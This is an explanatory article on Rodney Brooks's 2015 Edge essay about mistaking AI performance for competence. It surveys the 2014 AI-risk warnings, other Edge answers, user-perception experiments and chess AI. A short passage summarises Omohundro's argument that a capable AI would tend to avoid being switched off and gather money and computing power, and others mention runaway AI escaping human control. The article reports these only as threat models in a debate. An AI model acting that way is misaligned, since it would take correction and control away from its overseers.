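# Rodney Brooks on mistaking performance for competence in AI forecasts (Edge, 2015)

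## The 2015 Edge question and the warnings behind it

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), an essay of about a thousand words, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people grossly overestimate what artificial intelligence (AI) can do now and will do over the next few decades. In his view, they see a machine do one task well (performance) and credit it with the wider abilities of a person who could do that task (competence). He concluded that fears of runaway AI, meaning AI that escapes human control and conquers people or makes them irrelevant, are "not even remotely well grounded".

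By 2015, Brooks had spent some thirty years building robots that do a few things reliably. When he started at MIT in the 1980s, robots usually built a detailed internal model of the room, computed a plan from it, and only then moved. Brooks dropped the central model. His robots ran several simple behaviours at once, each linking sensors fairly directly to motors. One behaviour steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a higher behaviour could override a lower one when the two conflicted. Roboticists call this approach behaviour-based robotics. In his 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks complained that AI researchers had concentrated on chess-like puzzles and neglected seeing and moving. Chess is also the first example in his 2015 essay.

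Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory, and then the larger laboratory that absorbed it, from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics, which sold a two-armed factory robot called Baxter. He was at Rethink when he wrote the essay, though the Edge page now lists a later company, Robust.AI. Roomba owners don't assume that a machine that cleans floors tolerably well can also wash dishes, but Brooks was writing about machines whose performance at one task does lead people to assume they can do others.

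Brooks wrote the essay for Edge, a website published by the literary agent John Brockman, who put one question a year to a large circle of scientists, writers and technologists. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) collects 186 answers totaling about 131,500 words. In the prompt, Brockman wrote that the old philosophical debate over whether computers can "really" think had led to a new conversation about how to deal with the AIs that many people argue already exist. He took the word "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the phrase "Our Final Hour" from the cosmologist Martin Rees, and he quoted a recent warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking. He also asked whether AIs would expect civil rights, and told contributors to leave out science fiction.

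Brooks's essay names none of those three people. He wasn't answering his fellow contributors either. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and contributor, wrote in *Edge Essay* (2015) that they had not seen one another's responses before submitting. But Brooks knew the debate. In November 2014 Edge had published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that the mythology around AI did more damage than the algorithms. Brooks commented on it, and that month he also published his own post against the fear of malevolent AI.

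The answers came out as a book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, in October 2015. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's guide to the computer scientists' essays, lists the book at 541 pages. The institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI.

### The warnings of 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States that September. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) summarizes the book's core argument. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general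 intelligence, people could end up in the gorillas' position. People's one advantage is that they build the machine and so make the first move.

Bostrom's best-known illustration of what could go wrong is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. Chen (2014) retold it for a general audience in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* The superintelligence has no malice toward people, but they and everything around them consist of matter that it could turn into paper clips. The whole argument rests on the condition "if machines surpass us" and does not depend on how good the programs of 2014 were.

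Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the book a large audience. On 2 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes." At MIT on 24 October, in reply to an audience question, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. He added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) has the full exchange.

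A third statement bears more directly on Brooks because it contains a forecast. In a comment on Edge that later disappeared from the site, Musk wrote that progress outside narrow AI was "incredibly fast" and put the risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople confirmed to the press that the words were his, but said he had meant them as a private email to Brockman.

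On 2 December 2014, a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about his new communication system, which used basic AI to suggest the next word he might want. Hawking called such primitive AI very useful, but warned that a full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. He did not say when this might happen. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reported the view of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within the next few decades and was betting that it would be a positive force.

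The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with threats to human survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and published an open letter on AI research on 11 January. Four days later Musk gave $10 million for the kind of research the letter called for, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons. More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by the time CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, published its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

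The letter is much milder than Musk's or Hawking's warnings. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Its signatories noted steady progress, hoped for large benefits, and recommended research towards the modest-sounding goal that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Live Science covered the same letter under the headline *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* (2015). A reader who followed the debate through headlines would have found it hard to tell a call for research from a prediction of takeover. Brooks's closing paragraph, which refers only to "fears", does not distinguish them either.

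### What deep learning had just done

The technical cause of the excitement was the neural network, a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a small non-linear adjustment and passes the result on. To train the network, engineers show it an example, measure the error E between its output and the right answer, and work out how E would change if each weight w changed slightly. They then shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes all those derivatives efficiently, working from the output layer back to the input.

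Researchers had the method in the 1980s but lacked the computing power for it. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter* (2015) that computers could then simulate only a few hundred model neurons, with a single layer between input and output. Brooks explained that because only two or three layers worked in practice, engineers had to design the early processing of a sound or an image by hand. Deep learning trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and these networks learn the early steps too. Brooks called the new algorithms "spectacularly better" than those of three years before and credited new scientific ideas as well as faster computers and bigger data sets.

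The best-known result came in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered a network in ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from the network's five guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry. By late 2014 groups at Google and Stanford had networks that wrote short English captions for photographs. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought early that year, had a program that learned to play Atari video games using only the screen and the score.

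Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said of the Atari program that if a newborn baby did that, "you would think it was possessed". The remark comes from an interview in the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). Russell was joking, but the joke depends on the comparison that Brooks distrusted. A baby who mastered video games in hours would astonish people because of everything else such a baby could presumably do, whereas the network could do nothing else. Observers did have a better reason to be impressed, because DeepMind used one learning program for dozens of different games, with no built-in knowledge of any of them. Each game needed its own round of training, so no single trained network was general, but the method was broader than that of any chess program.

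### The other answers

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, came closest to Brooks. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015), he wrote that the hype far exceeded reality, and that learning to detect a cat from ten million video frames was a long way from understanding what a cat is. He saw exponential progress in narrow applications but barely more than linear progress towards general intelligence over five decades. Unlike Brooks, Marcus also tried to explain what was holding the field back. He thought faster computers and bigger data sets would not be enough, because evolution has given people innate assumptions that let them make sense of the world from very little data, and researchers would have to understand those assumptions first.

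Marcus pointed out that no machine could write an essay that would pass a freshman composition class, or pass an eighth-grade science exam. Within a decade, systems trained on very large amounts of text could do both, and that was the approach he had bet against. This counts against his forecast more than against his description of 2015.

Bostrom agreed with Brooks's description. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), he called machines "currently very bad at thinking" outside certain narrow domains. He added that there was little information about how far off superintelligence was, so a sensible forecaster would spread the probability over a wide range of dates. Brooks's charge of mistaking performance for competence therefore does not apply to Bostrom, who had not inferred anything from a chess program or a photo caption. It fits Musk's five-to-ten-year forecast better, although Musk said he was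 basing it on what he knew of groups like DeepMind, and he explicitly excluded narrow AI.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research and Russell's co-author, objected instead to treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower" in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms* (2015). He wrote that he had thought about the Middle East for an hour without finding a solution, and he doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. He added that some problems need more computing power than anyone will ever have, however clever the solver. Like Brooks, Norvig denied that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine has more or less of. But he was asking how much even a brilliant machine could achieve, while Brooks was asking what success at one task reveals about a machine.

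Brooks compared people who fear runaway AI to people who see better internal combustion engines and expect warp drives. Norvig also used the engine as a comparison, but pointed out that it had caused pollution, political instability over oil and a million deaths a year without turning into anything more exotic. He granted that pessimists "have a valid point" about the difficulty of building large AI systems safely, though he thought it applied to all complex systems, and he considered unemployment and inequality the most serious concern. He signed the open letter too, so signing it did not show that someone believed in an intelligence explosion.

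The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, argued in *Yes, But* (2015) that new technologies grow exponentially until they meet limits and the curve flattens into an S shape, at which point the extreme hopes and fears disappear. He agreed with Brooks about the fears but drew nearly the opposite lesson from chess. Both accepted that computers won by examining more moves. Brooks concluded that the computers were no closer to competence at chess. Gershenfeld called such judgements "moving goal posts" and suspected that intelligence is "a collection of really good hacks". If he is right, enough performances might add up to competence, and the gap that Brooks described would depend on how many hacks are still missing.

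Omohundro's prediction is more open to Brooks's criticism. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015), he described current systems as statistical models that classify and predict, then announced that the next generation would write and improve their own software and were "likely to self-improve rapidly". He did not explain how the first would lead to the second. His argument about danger does not depend on that timetable. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that avoids being switched off and gathers money and computing power, so a capable system would tend to do these things unless its designers built human values into it. He denied that such systems would be impossible to control, arguing that even the most powerful AI must obey physics and mathematics and so could not break a sufficiently hard cryptographic key.

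Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the problem lay in machines' goals. In his answer on Edge, Russell distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions, because a machine can pursue its objective very well and still act disastrously if the objective leaves out things people care about. He proposed that machines learn human values by watching what people do, and thought household robots would need this long before any superintelligence arrived. In reply to those who saw no risk for centuries, he recalled that less than a day passed between Ernest Rutherford's assertion that nobody would ever usefully extract atomic energy and Leó Szilárd's idea for a nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a confident expert can be badly wrong about timing, but not how often that happens.

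Yudkowsky had not read Brooks's essay, but he came close to answering it in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). He wrote that people can be concerned about superintelligence without believing it is coming soon, and that their concern is not refuted by saying it is decades away or by pointing to current algorithms "not being on a clear track toward generality". He borrowed an example from Russell: if aliens announced that they would land in sixty years, nobody would shrug. The example assumes the aliens will land, and Brooks thought people had no grounds for assuming the same about superintelligence. But it does separate when superintelligence might arrive from whether to prepare for it, which Brooks's essay treats as one question.

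Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who helped to set up both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, asked for less than any of them. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015), he recalled LA-602, the report in which Manhattan Project physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight. He argued that AI researchers should do their homework in the same way. Tallinn placed the report six months before the first nuclear test, but it is dated August 1946, a year after the test, though the physicists had worked on the question during the war. The case is a good precedent for taking an unlikely catastrophe seriously, but it is less useful as a model for the work itself. The physicists could calculate how fast burning nitrogen would lose heat, whereas in 2015 nobody had an equation for how a learning machine would behave once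 it was cleverer than its makers.

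## What Brooks means by performance and competence

Brooks began his essay with words people use about machines, such as "think" and "intelligence." Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called words like these suitcase words. A suitcase word packs many meanings together so that people can discuss something complicated in shorthand. Brooks wrote that people use these words both for what a machine did in a demonstration and for the general ability a human might have, and so they infer the general ability from the demonstration.

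Brooks doesn't formally define performance or competence, but his usage is clear enough. A program's performance at translating menus, for instance, is how accurately it translates them. Competence would also include what a good human translator normally understands, such as that soup is usually hot and that a guest with a nut allergy should avoid the satay.

Brooks (2017) discussed suitcase words further in a longer essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He pointed out that learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and that learning to write code is very different from learning one's way around a city. People who hear that a machine has "learned" something imagine the quick, sponge-like learning of a person. In 2017 the word usually meant that engineers had prepared special training data and a custom program for that one problem. Brooks listed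 22 verbs that mislead in this way, from "anticipate" to "write". The habit of using such words is hard to break, and his own 2015 essay describes an image-labelling algorithm that "knows" there is a baby in the picture.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Words such as "think" and "intelligence" cover both single performances and general competence.
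2. Among people, doing one task well is good evidence of related abilities.
3. Observers make the same inference when they watch a machine.
4. A machine's abilities do not come bundled together as a person's do.

Therefore observers overestimate machines.

The 2015 essay takes the claim about people for granted, and Brooks spelled it out only in 2017. Suppose a visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions. The stranger answers confidently in the visitor's language, and the directions seem to make sense. The visitor will probably think it worth asking how to pay on the local buses too. This is sensible, because someone who knows the streets has probably lived there, and people who live in a city tend to know about its buses. But a route-finding program that gives good directions has information about bus fares only if somebody supplied it.

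People are also fairly selective in what they infer from a performance. Brooks noted that anyone who can drive a car with a manual gearbox can presumably drive an automatic, but that we shouldn't assume a North American who drives an automatic can drive a manual. A study by Mercier (2026) gives some experimental support for people's skill at judging each other, since participants accurately predicted how another person would do at arithmetic. However, they were predicting within a single subject, while the visitor's guess about the buses requires an inference from one subject to another.

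The point about suitcase words is the least essential part of the argument. The words make the mistake easier to make and help it spread, but someone who watched a robot fold a shirt without hearing anyone describe it might still assume that it could fold a towel.

### The same success as evidence about a person and a machine

An example with invented numbers shows how the inference goes wrong. In a group of 100 people and a group of 100 machines, 60 members of each can give good directions and 60 know how to pay for the bus. The groups differ only in how often one member has both abilities.

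| Invented numbers | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Give good directions | 60 | 60 |
| Know how to pay for the bus | 60 | 60 |
| Do both | 54 | 39 |
| Chance of knowing about the bus after good directions | 54/60 = 90% | 39/60 = 65% |
| Chance of knowing about the bus after bad directions | 6/40 = 15% | 21/40 = 52.5% |

Before hearing any directions, a visitor has a 60 per cent chance of getting good advice about the bus from a member of either group. Good directions raise that chance to 90 per cent for a person but only to 65 per cent for a machine. The correlation between giving good directions and giving good bus advice is 0.75 among the people and 0.125 among the machines. A visitor who gets good directions from a machine and judges it as if it were a person will therefore overestimate its chance of giving good bus advice by 25 percentage points.

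After a failure, the same visitor will make the opposite mistake. Only 15 per cent of people who give bad directions know about the bus, so it makes sense to ask somebody else. The right figure for a machine is 52.5 per cent, so a visitor who judges it like a person underestimates it by 37.5 points. If the visitor tried all 100 machines, 60 would succeed and 40 would fail, and the errors would cancel out, making the average estimate exactly right at 60 per cent.

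The four premises show that people will misjudge machines, but not that they will overestimate them. People may overestimate machines because they mostly hear about successes. Brooks said something close to this in 2017, when he complained that researchers and their press offices are eager to claim progress and that careful qualifications get lost before the headline is written.

The other possibility is that the machine lacks the related abilities altogether, which was usually the case in 2015. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a program trained to pick out pedestrians in a street scene. It can tell a pedestrian from a street sign, but nobody should expect it to know what the sign says, as a human driver automatically would. Almost any guess about what else such a narrow system can do will be too high. Because Brooks was writing about narrow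 systems, he had good reason to warn only about overestimation. People can also underestimate a general-purpose model, because it does have many other abilities.

### When failure misleads

Linguists and psychologists use "competence" and "performance" differently from Brooks. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky used competence for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance for what the speaker actually says and understands. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence more generally as the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising that capacity.

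Competence in Chomsky's sense can be quite narrow, since it may underlie a single capacity, while competence in Brooks's sense always extends to neighbouring tasks. Brooks also warns that a system may perform well with little competence, whereas Chomsky points out that a person may perform badly despite having the relevant knowledge.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied Chomsky's distinction to machines. Machine-learning systems that come close to human accuracy still make mistakes that no person would make, and Firestone asked how to tell whether such a mistake reflects a deep difference in ability or something superficial. Language models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" illustrate the problem. A language model usually receives text in chunks of several letters, so a wrong count may come from the form of the input rather than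 an inability to count.

Brooks knew that people draw conclusions from failure. In his 2017 essay, a shopper in a large hardware store asks an employee for an electrical fitting, ends up among the garden tools, and won't ask the same employee about bathroom fixtures. Brooks presented this as sound reasoning about a person but never added that it could be unsound about a machine. By July 2024 he had made the one-sided version the first of his "three laws" of AI. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks (2024) wrote that when people see an AI system perform a task, they immediately estimate its competence in areas that seem related, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated."

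### What people infer from watching an AI

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on this. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one observed answer to expectations about others, which they call the human generalization function. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

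In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers then favoured pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, so the full collection exaggerates how often people generalise. The pilot result fits Brooks's first law, which refers only to areas that "seem related", better than it fits the 2015 essay, in which people infer general competence from a performance.

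When people did generalise, they followed a regular pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did about 81 per cent of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model's first answer was correct managed 60 per cent. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent), which counts against the idea that people notice only success.

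Some cases match what Brooks described. Respondents who saw a language model solve an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic. But Llama-2, a model from Meta, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but failed to identify which of two acts was clearly wrong.

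Vafa and colleagues also tested whether more capable models mislead people less. They scored each belief with the formula yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the believed chance that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight given to doubting the model when it is wrong. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). At α = 1, a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-4 had the best average score of eight models, 0.569. At α = 99, a threshold of 99 per cent, it had the worst, 0.379. This is weak evidence that better models create more false confidence, because the best model at that threshold scored only 0.392 and the beliefs came from BERT's imitation of the respondents.

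Nobody in that survey judged a person, so it can't show whether people treat machines as they treat each other. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) made that comparison directly in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. It got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for the average adult. It failed roughly a fifth of both the problems people found easy and those they found hard. The researchers asked 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on some of the problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do.

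Both groups expected less success on problems that people find hard. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, expected success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although for ChatGPT it should not have fallen at all. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. In their model, people perceive a problem's difficulty for an AI as λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where δ_H is its difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Participants also thought machines were better at maths in general, which alone would make their expectations fall more slowly, so the results do not imply that λ is about one half.

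This supports Brooks's claim that people carry human expectations over to machines, but not his conclusion. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to score 80 per cent, slightly below its real score. They expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

A second experiment did find overuse. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants make 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and showed them the result each time. People were better at one set of problems (78 per cent against 66) and the AI was much better at the other (66 per cent against 23), so the best policy was to divide the work. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenters presented it as a "black box" and removed the human touches. This result suggests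 that Brooks was right to blame human words for encouraging human-style inferences, although the experiment changed several things besides the words.

The third experiment had the opposite result. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. Some parents saw useless answers that a person might have given, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless answers that were further off the subject, such as a recommendation for baby food. In the first group, 49 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with only 39 per cent in the second. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the mistakes that were further off the subject had put some parents off a good system.

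An earlier trivia experiment raises a different difficulty for Brooks. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and to estimate the scores of either another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the two for accuracy in each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, and another person by 0.8. Even participants who saw the real scores thought an AI's abilities in the four topics were much more closely correlated than a person's. They therefore credited the AI with a more unified intelligence than they would expect in a person, which would make overestimation after a success worse than Brooks's account implies.

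Two follow-ups from 2026 looked at what happens as people gain experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. For every 10 points of extra confidence people had in the assistant at the end of one task, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they should have according to probability theory. The researchers assumed that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same and its accuracy on one task might reasonably be evidence of its accuracy on another. Low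 confidence also carries over, so a bad experience with grammar would make people too doubtful of the assistant's answers about pictures.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of human projection. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants had seen ten results arranged by difficulty, and perhaps the pattern was so plain that they didn't need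 to rely on what they knew about people.

The experiments give good support to the claim that people generalise from an AI's performance, often as they would from a person's. They give much less support to the words "usually" and "wildly" in Brooks's first law. Nearly all of them concern one language model or simulated assistant and a narrow set of questions. None measured people's predictions of what AI in general would be able to do in twenty years, which was the judgement that worried Brooks in 2015.

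### Capable in an unhuman way

Brooks measures competence by what a person could do, so a machine might lack competence in his sense and still be broadly capable. Anthis and colleagues mention the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, and which people rely on without hesitation because they know what to expect. A machine with several thousand such abilities, in a combination no human has, might fail any test based on the abilities humans have together but still do a large share of the work that people do.

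Comparing machines with people also risks overrating the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human competence. It points out that critics have examined the performance of machines closely but have rarely been as sceptical about the humans in the comparison. The people in Brooks's examples tend to be well informed, but real strangers sometimes give confident directions to the wrong street, and most fluent speakers of a language can't state its grammar rules.

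Brooks later applied his distinction to large language models. In a passage reposted as *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he observed that a person who handles language easily can usually also reason and tell whether many statements are true. He then said that language models have none of these abilities and can only predict likely next words. His argument applies fairly to these models, because fluent prose was never good evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't follow that they can't reason. A performance that doesn't prove an ability doesn't disprove it either, so someone has to test for it. Predicting the next line of a proof may require following the proof, and later models reason well enough about hard mathematical problems that Brooks's denial no longer holds.

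The distinction is easier to defend for robots. Brooks returned to them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the latest yearly review of his 2018 forecasts, and compared robots with children under the heading "Capabilities and Competences". A four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house, get around the clutter, climb the stairs and open doors with kinds of handles they have never seen. A nine-year-old could do nearly everything a delivery driver does on foot, if the packages were light. Humanoid robots can dance and somersault, but Brooks called this "humanoid robot theater" because engineers have trained the robots for exactly those moves on exactly those floors and walls.

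Brooks did not define competence here either, and the meaning has shifted a little. In 2015 a competent system could also do related tasks. In 2026 he emphasized doing the same ordinary tasks somewhere new, at the first attempt. This version depends less on what a machine "knows" or "understands" and is much easier to test, since anyone with a robot and access to an unfamiliar house could try it. Brooks still wanted an agent with an ongoing understanding of the world, which a single visit would not establish. Such an agent can tell what has changed since yesterday and what will probably be the same tomorrow.

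## The essay's examples then and now: chess, photographs and robots

### Chess

Brooks chose chess as his first example because computers had beaten the world champion in 1997 but, he thought, were still nowhere near human competence at the game. He wrote that all chess programs used brute-force tree search, that they could not really explain why a move was good, and that they could teach a person only as sparring partners.

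A tree search tries every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on to some depth. It rarely reaches the end of the game, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 810,000 sequences after two moves by each side and 729 million after three. So the program scores the last position in each sequence with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that adds up points for things like extra pieces and a safe king. It then works backwards with the rule V(s) = max[−V(s′)], where V is the value of a position to the player about to move and s′ is any position one move after s. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player moving.

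This was a fair account of the strong programs of 2014, although "brute force" was already a loose term because they skipped large parts of the tree of possible moves. It became outdated in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Its search focuses on the promising moves and is much more selective than that of the earlier programs.

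AlphaZero still needs that search to play its best. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between programs in which AlphaZero earned a rating of 2470 with search and at most 1992 without it. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent of the available points.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a chess program that does not search. They took 10 million online games and used Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to reproduce those 15.3 billion estimates. The transformer scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people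 in fast online games, but only 2299 against other programs.

Brooks's "all" is therefore wrong today. But the transformer learned from Stockfish, which does search, and a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the training data.

In 2017 Brooks added that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, whereas Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo could not. The transformer's results partly support him. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that the transformer falls to nearly amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. They also trained simple classifiers to detect human chess concepts in the network's internal activity. The best one recognised a knight outpost (a well-protected advanced square for a knight) with 84 per cent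 accuracy in ordinary positions and 72 per cent in Chess960. Some of that drop may come from the classifiers, which were trained on ordinary positions. However, Stockfish, the search program from which the transformer learned, plays Chess960 extremely well, because a search can start from any arrangement of pieces.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

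The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values of its entries that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along the worse one. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new ones. They also discarded concepts they could reconstruct just as well from human games.

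Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

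In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position.

The experiment goes beyond the sparring partner Brooks described, because the grandmasters learned from worked examples instead of playing against the machine. However, researchers found the concepts, chose the puzzles and wrote the paper's descriptions. The grandmasters saw only moves, with no explanation of what connected them. Humans still had to draw the inferences and analogies, as Brooks had written.

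### Can a machine explain a chess move?

Language models can produce an explanation of any move, but a lot of what they write about chess is false. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. They split each explanation into small factual claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop", and had another language model check them using chess software.

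| Results in per cent, except the last two columns | False claims, alone | False claims, with chess tools | Expert ideas covered, alone | Expert ideas covered, with tools | Bad-move score, alone | Bad-move score, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 | 58.3 | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 | 7.5 | 58.2 | 60.9 | 22.2 | 50.0 |

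The bad-move score, which runs from 0 to 100, rewards a model for noticing bad moves and penalises it for criticising good ones. GPT-5.4's large improvement mostly shows that it can report an engine's verdict. The tools did not help it find the ideas a strong player would mention. Four experienced players checked a sample of the claims and found errors that the automatic checker had missed, so the real error rates may be higher.

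Two months later, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) presented QUEEN, a model that plays chess well and explains its moves well. They connected a strong chess network, Leela, to a small language model and trained the connection with questions about positions. The combined model then explained the positions that would follow each of its top three moves, and another language model merged these into an explanation of the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN on the merged explanations and repeated the process seven times. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 2071.

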